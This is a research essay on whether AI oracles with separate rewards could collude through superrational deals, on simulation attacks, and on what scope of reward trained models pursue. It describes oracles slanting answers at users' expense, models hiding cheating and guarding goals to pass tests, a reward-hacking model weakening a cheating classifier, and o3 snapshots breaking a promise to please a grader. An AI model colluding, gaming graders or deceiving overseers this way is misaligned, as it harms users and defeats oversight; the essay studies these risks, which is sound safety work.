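A sum is much safer if no answer can affect another question's score. In one version of Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, people ask the oracle several questions together, and it receives the sum of its scores only if nobody reads any of the answers. When nobody reads them, no answer can influence another question, so the oracle maximises the sum by answering each question honestly. The sales company could copy this by asking for all ten forecasts in the first month. The tenth month's forecast would then lack nine months of sales figures, a considerable loss.

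### When separately labelled oracles cooperate

Ten oracles with ten labels answer plainly if each treats the others' answers as given. A superrational oracle doesn't treat them as given, and *Open Problems with Myopia* showed how superrational reasoning can produce deals between episodes.

Cooperation requires everyone taking part to gain. In the ring of ten copies, each copy gains because it gives up 0.1 and gets 0.3 back. In the line of monthly forecasts, nobody can repay run 1, so it has no reason to cooperate, and the other runs can then drop out in turn.

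The oracles must also reason alike and believe that the others exist. Let $b$ be the probability an oracle gives to its neighbour in the ring existing, and let $s$ be how much more likely that neighbour, if it exists, is to slant given that this oracle slants. Slanting is then worthwhile if

$$0.3\,b\,s > 0.1,$$

that is, if $bs$ is above one third. An oracle that is sure its neighbour exists needs $s$ above one third, while one that thinks the neighbour is as likely as not to exist needs $s$ above two thirds. Larger stakes lower the threshold. If the gain were a hundred times the cost, $bs$ would only have to exceed 0.01, so a faint resemblance to an oracle that may not exist would be enough.

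Caspar Oesterheld takes this reasoning to its limit in a paper on cooperating with distant civilisations in a very large universe. He argues that to get the full gains from trade, all the collaborators should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. Ten oracles with the utilities $R_1$ to $R_{10}$ would then all maximise a weighted sum of reward over all ten episodes, which the separate labels were meant to prevent. The argument applies only where there are gains to share, so it covers the ring but not the line on its own. Run 1 in the line would have a reason to join only if it got some benefit from elsewhere, such as from oracles in another company's deployment.

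Armstrong has argued that superrational reasoning can break both oracle designs he had helped to propose, because separately rewarded oracles could each answer in a way that benefits the others at their users' expense. He added that whether superrational oracles would do this depends on the details of their decision theories, their incentives and the set-up, including the designers' security precautions.

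Armstrong says that building only one oracle doesn't solve the problem unless the oracle is sure it is the only one. In the discussion, cousin_it worried that an oracle that knows less is more exposed, because it can't rule out other oracles, so the problem could appear early in oracle development. Armstrong thought the probability of success was not too high at first, since the plan works only if another oracle is in the right situation within the required time.

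It also matters whether the partners will ever interact. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, compares a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself in the next room with one against a copy in the next universe. You decide without contact in both cases, but you will interact with the copy in the next room afterwards. He uses the term "fully" acausal trade only for partners who never interact, and says that his simple way of blocking trade works for them but not for the copy in the next room. Oracles that serve people in the same world are like the copy in the next room, because others can later see each oracle's answers and reward it for them.

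A deal that relies on later rewards raises the question of why anyone would give them. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on AI motivations from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses an AI in which each action cares only about its own reward. If several actions together take control of the reward system, those in control at the end can reward whichever actions they like, and they have no selfish reason to reward the ones that helped them get there. The essay compares this to Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller who promises to pay a driver for a lift but no longer has a reason to pay once he reaches town. According to the essay, reinforcement learning in theory selects for causal agents, which would not pay the driver.

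Free-riding is another obstacle. If every action gets the maximum reward once the plan succeeds, but each bears its own risk of being caught, each does better by leaving the risky work to the others. The actions in control at the end could reward each action according to its contribution, but they might judge contributions poorly.

Redwood Research still calls the arguments that such cooperation is difficult "very fragile", mainly because an AI would give up so little by rewarding a helper in return. If giving the helper a reward of 1 reduces the giver's own reward by 0.001, the giver only has to value the helper's reward at more than a thousandth of its own. A vague disposition to accept very good deals that require giving up almost nothing would also be enough. This seems right to me about repayment, but it does less to remove free-riding, since an AI choosing an action can still hold back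 if it expects to share in the reward anyway.

Oracles with separate rewards can also distort events together without any deal. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own answer, but it expects people to read the other's. The fictional company, for example, earns 4.2 plus 60% of whatever forecast the public sees. If one oracle publishes 6, the other forecasts 7.8, and the first would then forecast 8.88. The two forecasts are consistent with each other only when both are 10.5. The design was supposed to rule out this self-fulfilling forecast, which can arise even if neither oracle cares about the other's reward.

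### Fixing the oracle's position first

Armstrong also proposed a decision theory meant to make an oracle refuse every such deal. He first explains why causal decision theory is not enough when someone else may have built the other oracle. Suppose two forecasting oracles each score 0.6 if both answer honestly and 0.9 if both shade their forecasts in a matching way. If only one shades, it scores 0.2 and the honest one scores 0.5. One oracle uses causal decision theory, and the other, which doesn't, commits itself to shading. The causal oracle can read the other's code and see the commitment, so it shades too, because shading now earns it 0.9 and honesty 0.5.

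A commitment like this would not change a causal oracle's answer in the ring or the line, where a plain answer scores 0.1 more whatever the others do. It works here because the best reply to a shaded forecast is another shaded forecast.

Armstrong's remedy has two steps and uses a default answer $a_0$ that the designers choose. The oracle first works out what the rest of the world would be like if its own algorithm produced $a_0$. In this step it reasons as functional decision theory does, so it assumes that any copies or simulations of it also produce $a_0$. Call the resulting world $W_0$. It then keeps $W_0$ fixed and chooses its actual answer as a causal agent would:

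$$a^* = \arg\max_a E[\,U \mid do(a),\, W_0\,].$$

In the forecasting example, suppose the default is the honest answer. The other oracle is then honest in $W_0$, and the best reply is to be honest too, since that earns 0.6 rather than 0.2. The deal fails because the oracle never treats its own willingness to shade as something that could influence its partner.

If the designers had made the shaded forecast the default, the oracle would have expected its partner to shade and would have shaded too. Armstrong notes that in stag hunts, games in which two players do best by matching each other's choice, an oracle playing against a copy of itself also ends up choosing the default. In the ring, though, any default leads to plain answers, because a plain answer is best whatever the neighbour does.

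The other oracle might also pretend that it would shade no matter what. An oracle that accepted this as a fact would shade in reply. Armstrong says that the oracle has to notice when its partner's stubbornness is a strategy, and when an earlier agent built the partner to be stubborn for this purpose. A commenter raised a related difficulty. The oracle may assume that it will give the default answer, but its partner doesn't necessarily know this.

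Armstrong acknowledges that this is a bad decision theory for most purposes. The oracle takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and betrays its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma. It can also misjudge what others will do, because it models their response to the default while they respond to its real answer. It would design a successor that reasons differently, so the designers must ensure that neither training nor the oracle itself removes the rule. This is close to the "dumb decision theory" that Xu and Hubinger wanted, and has the same weakness.

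None of this works if the oracle doesn't know which oracle it is. Even a causal agent with that uncertainty can ask which policy would be best for all its copies to follow, and the default answer then no longer prevents cooperation. Armstrong therefore requires the designers to specify the oracle's position before it considers any policy or action. They tell it that it is the oracle in this box, at this time, answering this question, and that if it isn't, it should behave as if it were. An updateless version of his theory would have to be updated on its position from the start, which he says makes "updateless" a misnomer.

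This is the same requirement as writing a separate label into each run before it ranks policies. In the sales example, fixing the position removes the weight on other episodes, and the default answer handles any remaining cooperation between the labelled runs.

| Oracle | Ten questions in a ring, total | Ten questions in a line, total |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless, position not fixed, equal weights | 8.0 (all slanted) | 7.8 |
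| Position fixed, expects the others to match it | 8.0 (all slanted) | 7.5, or 6.0 if the deal unravels |
| Position fixed, assumes the others give the plain default | 6.0 (all plain) | 6.0 |

Armstrong points out that timing can undo these protections. Even causal oracles restricted to short lists of answers can work together if each sees the previous answer before choosing its own and all are still waiting for their rewards, because the first oracle's answer then causes the second to complete the plan. Causal oracles and oracles that use his theory are safe from this if they answer simultaneously and in isolation. He also considers oracles safe if their episodes don't overlap and they know their positions.

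### Which box is "this box"?

Designers who tell an oracle that it is "the oracle in this box" assume that the phrase picks out one box. Ofer, the commenter who raised the worry about lucky copies, asked how they could specify this. If the oracle is a model that learned from examples, a distant superintelligence could be simulating its whole environment, and could have generated its present question and all its training data. The simulated box would have the same serial number, date and question as the box the designers have in mind, so the description would fit both equally well.

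Whoever runs a simulation can decide what earns reward in it. Suppose the oracle assigns probability $q$ to being in a simulation that gives reward 1 for one particular answer and 0 for any other. In the real world, that answer scores 0.5 and a plain answer scores 0.6. Giving the simulator's answer instead of the plain one changes the expected reward by $q - 0.1(1-q)$, which is positive when $q$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the simulator's answer scored 0 in the real world, $q$ would have to be above 37.5%. A simulator could also raise $q$ by running many copies. With a thousand simulated runs and one real one, an oracle that considers itself equally likely to be in any of them assigns a probability of about one in a thousand to being in the real one.

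One possible solution is to define the label by the oracle's own records instead of by a place in the world. Michael Cohen gave this answer when Ofer asked whether BoMAI, the boxed design that picks a policy for each episode, might try to make episode 117 happen many times. Cohen replied that in BoMAI's world-models, episode 117 is just a particular stretch of the sequence of actions, observations and rewards, and no action makes it happen twice. Ofer responded with the worry about lucky copies, that BoMAI might write something that leads people to run it again under conditions where it scores well.

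Cohen granted that one could construct a world-model of this kind, in which the reward is the one given to a randomly chosen instance of the algorithm. He said that the extra runs would require the operator to leave the room, which ends the episode, and that BoMAI would discard the model if the instances ever received different observations or rewards. These replies rely on BoMAI having learned the right model. Cohen and colleagues prove only that BoMAI becomes unambitious in the limit, and they offer informal arguments for the period before that.

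A commenter replying to Ofer under Armstrong's proposal suggested ruling out simulations through the oracle's prior. The designers would describe two kinds of world that fit everything the oracle observes, one with a whole galaxy of stars that obey physical laws and the other with an AI that produces the same observations, and would have the oracle give the second kind a prior probability of zero. With $q$ at zero, nothing a simulator offers can affect the choice, and no later evidence can raise the probability. The commenter conceded that this fails against a superintelligence able to simulate the whole reachable universe, since the simulation would then contain the galaxy too, but argued that it works against most others.

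Ofer replied that this assumes the designers can set the prior before they build the oracle. If they instead train a large model until it answers questions well, they choose the data and the scoring but control the resulting prior only indirectly. Putting the instruction in the question wouldn't help, because a simulator can include the same instruction in its simulated questions and still reward whatever answer it wants. Like the number on the page given to the single program, the instruction would be one more input to a system that already had its way of weighing worlds.

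## What scope of reward trained models pursue

The oracle in these arguments is assumed to have a reward with a particular scope and a particular way of choosing. Developers of language models don't program in either one directly. They train the model on a large body of text (pretraining) and later with reinforcement learning, then have to find out what it has learned to pursue and how it reasons.

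If a trained oracle cares only about its reward on the present question, the remaining risk comes from how it chooses. An oracle that also cares about reward on other questions will slant its first nine sales forecasts, even if it is a causal oracle.

### One episode's reward, or every copy's

Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, which need not be one conversation. If developers reward a model for a piece of work and then separately reward it for an honest account of how it did the work, the account is its own episode. Several conversations can also form one episode if they contribute to a single reward.

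A forum essay from 2026 distinguishes two kinds of model that pursue reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward-seeker maximises only the reward on its current episode, which reinforces its present action. A beyond-episode reward-seeker maximises reward for a wider "self", such as every copy of the model that runs on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The first kind's reward is indexical, while the second's is close to the total reading of "my reward".

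Pretraining may favour the wider goal. Text about AI systems often refers to a model in the singular, by name, and developers then train the model to have a stable character that all its copies share. By the time the model starts to pursue reward, it may think of itself as the weights, or as everything with the same name.

When episodes affect one another, reinforcement learning tends to train away the goal of getting reward beyond the current episode. Suppose a model cheated on a task and must now give an account of what it did, which is rewarded separately. An honest account might lead the developers to close the loophole, which would reduce the reward later copies get. A model that cares about reward beyond the episode therefore has a reason to hide the cheating, and if it does, it scores worse on the account than a model that cares only about the current episode and confesses. Similarly,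 if copies work on a shared codebase and developers reward each for its own part, a copy that helps another has less effort to spend on its own score.

If training episodes are isolated, both kinds of model earn the same reward and this pressure disappears. The sum over questions then separates, so an updateless oracle would also go unnoticed in training. The difference would appear only later, when people started acting on the answers.

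A beyond-episode seeker can also imitate an on-episode seeker throughout training, so that training has nothing to correct. The essay calls this goal-guarding. It requires the model to understand its training well and to resist easy chances to help other copies. It may also be easier for training to change the model's goal than to teach it this imitation, since the two goals differ only in whose reward counts. However, a goal-guarding model tries to pass developers' tests, whereas an on-episode seeker has no stake in reaching deployment. Notes that copies leave for each other could also widen a model's goal after most testing is over.

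Based on these reasons, the essay gives the credences below for reward-seekers in the near future. The last two columns show what each kind would do with the ten sales forecasts if it reasoned causally and knew whether it was in training.

| Kind of reward-seeker | Credence | Forecasts in training | Forecasts in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% | plain | plain |
| Beyond-episode, goal-guarding | 25% | plain | slanted on 1 to 9 |
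| Beyond-episode, not goal-guarding | 20% | slanted on 1 to 9 | slanted on 1 to 9 |

These are tentative judgements, not measurements, and they leave out the chance that a model isn't a reward-seeker at all. They suggest that an oracle trained on single questions could easily pursue the wrong scope of reward, whatever its decision theory. The essay adds, more speculatively, that reflection may lead a model to the wider goal, because it may come to see the line between episodes as arbitrary.

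### Copies that work on one task

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also doubts that models will learn an indexical notion of reward. He was replying to a forum post that gave two reasons to expect one, the first being that pretraining favours it. Meinke answered that the same argument could equally favour goals that point to something in the real world.

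The second reason was that training several agents together forces each to care about its own reward. Meinke found this plausible but pointed to an opposing pressure. An agent with a long task may delegate parts of it to copies of itself, or continue from a summary after its working memory fills up, and it then does better if it identifies with the other instances. He expects current training to contain much more of this kind of work than competition between agents.

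Redwood Research's definition weakens this argument somewhat. Under it, copies that share one reward belong to one episode, so a model that identifies with them may still be an on-episode seeker. It is unclear whether a model that learns to treat its helpers as itself would also treat copies that answer other people's questions for separate rewards that way.

Meinke also mentions a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. This one had learned reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating on the task. When asked to write instructions for a classifier that detects such cheating, it reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without being obvious, even though the classifier would never judge the model's current episode. Meinke thinks the model wanted to make reward easier for future copies to get, and calls this mild evidence for a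 non-indexical goal.

The evidence is mild partly because the researchers had built the model to cheat. The model might also have acquired a general tendency to resist checks on cheating, which would lead to the same sabotage even if it did not value later copies' rewards.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly models follow the automated grader that scores them in training. This is hard to see from ordinary behaviour, because a model that wants to please the grader acts the same as one that wants to do what the developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

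The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed. They generated thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained one copy of a model on this set and another on a set with the preferences reversed. If each copy uses the quotation marks its grader supposedly prefers, the model puts the grader's preferences ahead of the leadership's.

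The method was first checked on models trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It picked out the right party in most tests, though it did worse on the model trained to please users. It was then applied to four snapshots from the capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while the model's choices in conflicts between the other parties changed much less.

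In one experiment on honesty, the model needed a tool to finish a coding task but had to promise a supervisor never to use it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%.

Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to edit the tests meant to check their code. When choosing between two coding styles, one model shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

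This is much better evidence of reward-seeking than one transcript, although Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the trend comes from a single training run and that most of the tasks were short. But it gives little evidence about the scope of reward the model pursues. The main experiments put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, but never put one episode's reward in conflict with another's. A model that wants a high score for this answer and a model that wants high scores for all its copies would both break the promise.

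The same method could probably test whether a model pursues reward beyond the current episode. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that some useless habit, such as ending each file with a particular comment, slightly lowers the score on the present task but raises scores in later sessions. They could teach another copy that the habit lowers the present score by the same amount and has no later effect. If only the first copy kept the habit, the model would be giving up reward now for reward in other episodes. The higher later scores would have to bring no benefit to users, since a model might otherwise keep the habit to be helpful.

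### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

Researchers have tested scope directly on much simpler learners. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowered the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
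|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating, like slanting a forecast, gives up some reward now for more later. An agent that always cooperates earns an average reward of 0, compared with −1/2 for one that always defects. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so an agent with the intended scope should always defect.

Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely if a high reward follows it, almost always defected. Population-based training trains many agents side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Adding it left the rewards unchanged, but agents now often cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals.

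Selection between agents compares the performance of whole policies. An agent that has been cooperating benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it scores higher than a steady defector even if the comparison uses only one round's reward. Selection therefore favours the policy with the higher average reward, much as ranking policies from the prior does, although no agent reasons about policies.

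Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, sometimes cooperated without any such selection. If cooperation and defection were equally common in the previous round, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent usually repeats its previous action, so its estimate for cooperating is close to 0 while it mostly cooperates, and its estimate for defecting is close to −1/2 while it mostly defects. Cooperation looks better when those two estimates are compared. In one set of five runs, three agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

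The REINFORCE agents fit Redwood Research's view that reinforcement learning in theory selects for causal agents. The other two results show that some training methods can favour choices an evidential agent would make.

Another test by Krueger and colleagues resembles the sales oracle. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so zero is the best honest prediction for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. Raising the second prediction to 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. Ordinary training kept the predictions honest, while population-based training with many learners raised the second one.

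The researchers also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that the next occupant gets the benefit of its cooperation. This brought cooperation down to nearly the level of ordinary training, though it still reached 20% with ten agents and selection after every round. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster.

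In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode", the unit that developers choose to call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training directly pushes the model to optimise. A game of chess may be both. Predicting a single word is probably not an incentivized episode, because training a language model to predict text also rewards it for preparing to predict later words.

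Getting the incentivized episode right doesn't determine what the model pursues. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. An agent that tries to maximize its coins over all time may collect just as many in those ten minutes, in which case training puts no direct pressure on it to change.

### Sixty-four rounds that look the same

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, deliberately score behaviour over a series of rounds. They want agents with no preference about how long they run, since such agents would have no reason to resist shutdown. Their agent collects coins on a small grid. In the main example, a round ends after four moves unless the agent presses a button, which adds four more moves and puts a more valuable coin within reach.

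They call each round a mini-episode and group 64 of them into a meta-episode. In mini-episode $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N_i(l) - \frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

where $N_i(l)$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length of round in the series, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect in a round of this length, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. The rule, called DReST, pays less for a length the agent has chosen often. After four long rounds in a row, it multiplies the reward for a fifth by 0.81 and the reward for a short one by about 1.23.

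The agent can't tell which mini-episode it is in, so it can't plan to alternate between lengths. If it collects all it can every time, it earns a total of about 18.8 by always choosing the same length and about 66.9 on average by tossing a fair coin each time. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes the expected total over the series must choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible in each. The earlier case, in which two identical questions earned reward only if the answers differed, had the same structure.

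The DReST agents learned to press the button about half the time, while ordinary agents pressed it nearly every time. On a scale where an even coin toss scores 1, the DReST agents' choices had an average randomness of 0.995, compared with 0.199 for the ordinary agents. The DReST agents collected 90% of the coins available for the lengths they chose, and the ordinary agents collected 94%. The learners were small lookup tables, so these results are only weak evidence about language models.

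It also leaves open whether the agents pursue reward for the present mini-episode or for the whole series. If the agent tosses a fair coin in all the other mini-episodes, both lengths have the same expected reward in this one, so even an agent that cared only about the present mini-episode would have no reason to stop tossing the coin. If the mini-episodes were numbered, the two goals would lead to different behavior. An agent pursuing reward only for the present mini-episode would always pick whichever length it had used less, and would earn about 65.7 in total. An agent pursuing reward for the whole series could choose 32 long rounds and then 32 short ones, earning about 15.9 in the first half but about 102 overall.

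### How language models answer Newcomb's problem

There is less evidence about updateless choice. Most tests consist of questions about what someone should do in Newcomb's problem. Evidential and updateless decision theory both recommend taking only one box, so a model that gives that answer could be following either.

In *every major llm endorses newcomb one boxing*, an informal test from 2025, every model tested chose one box, and none cited functional or updateless decision theory. A commenter thought the models had partly learned the answer from forum discussions, since some called the predictor "Omega", a name few philosophers would use.

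*every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026) repeated the question with models from early 2026 and added the Sleeping Beauty problem. "Smoking" in the title refers to a standard case in which smoking is harmless but a gene causes both smoking and cancer. A causal agent smokes, while a simple evidential agent abstains because smoking is evidence of having the gene. Functional and updateless theorists usually recommend smoking and taking one box, the combination in the title. An evidential agent that has already noticed its urge to smoke can make the same choices, so even this combination doesn't show that a model reasons updatelessly.

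In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that one-boxing was more common among models that did better on decision theory questions and on general tests of ability. If this continues, more capable oracles will be less inclined to reason causally, and several protections against deals between oracles depend on causal reasoning.

*Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, put 64 variants of Newcomb-like problems to 15 leading models and collected six answers per model and problem, 5,760 in total. Support for the evidential option averaged 84%. The thesis compares only causal and evidential decision theory, so the 84% would include any updateless reasoning that favoured the evidential option.

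A team at Redwood Research created a larger set of questions called DTBench, most of which Oesterheld wrote. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, publishes results for it. DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. The distinction matters here because a model can understand updateless theory without following it.

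*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two models are by how often they give the same answer to questions of this kind. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time. The paper argues that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate, which superrational deals between oracles require.

One of its sample questions concerns updating. Alice is about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the model must say whether she should wear a sleep mask. If she is an evidential agent, she will take both boxes if she sees the million. The predictor foresees this and leaves the million out, so she does better wearing the mask. An updateless Alice doesn't need the mask because she would take one box whatever she saw.

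Counterfactual mugging would test a model's own inclination more directly, because updateless agents pay and causal and evidential agents don't. There seem to be no published results for it alone. Paying in a story would also be weak evidence of what a model does when its own reward is at stake.

A stronger test would combine the mugging with linked questions like the ten sales forecasts, and use real rewards in both. A model that reasons causally and seeks reward beyond the episode would slant its forecasts, and so would an updateless oracle with an indexical reward. Of the two, only the oracle would pay in the mugging, and only if its prior gave heads enough probability.
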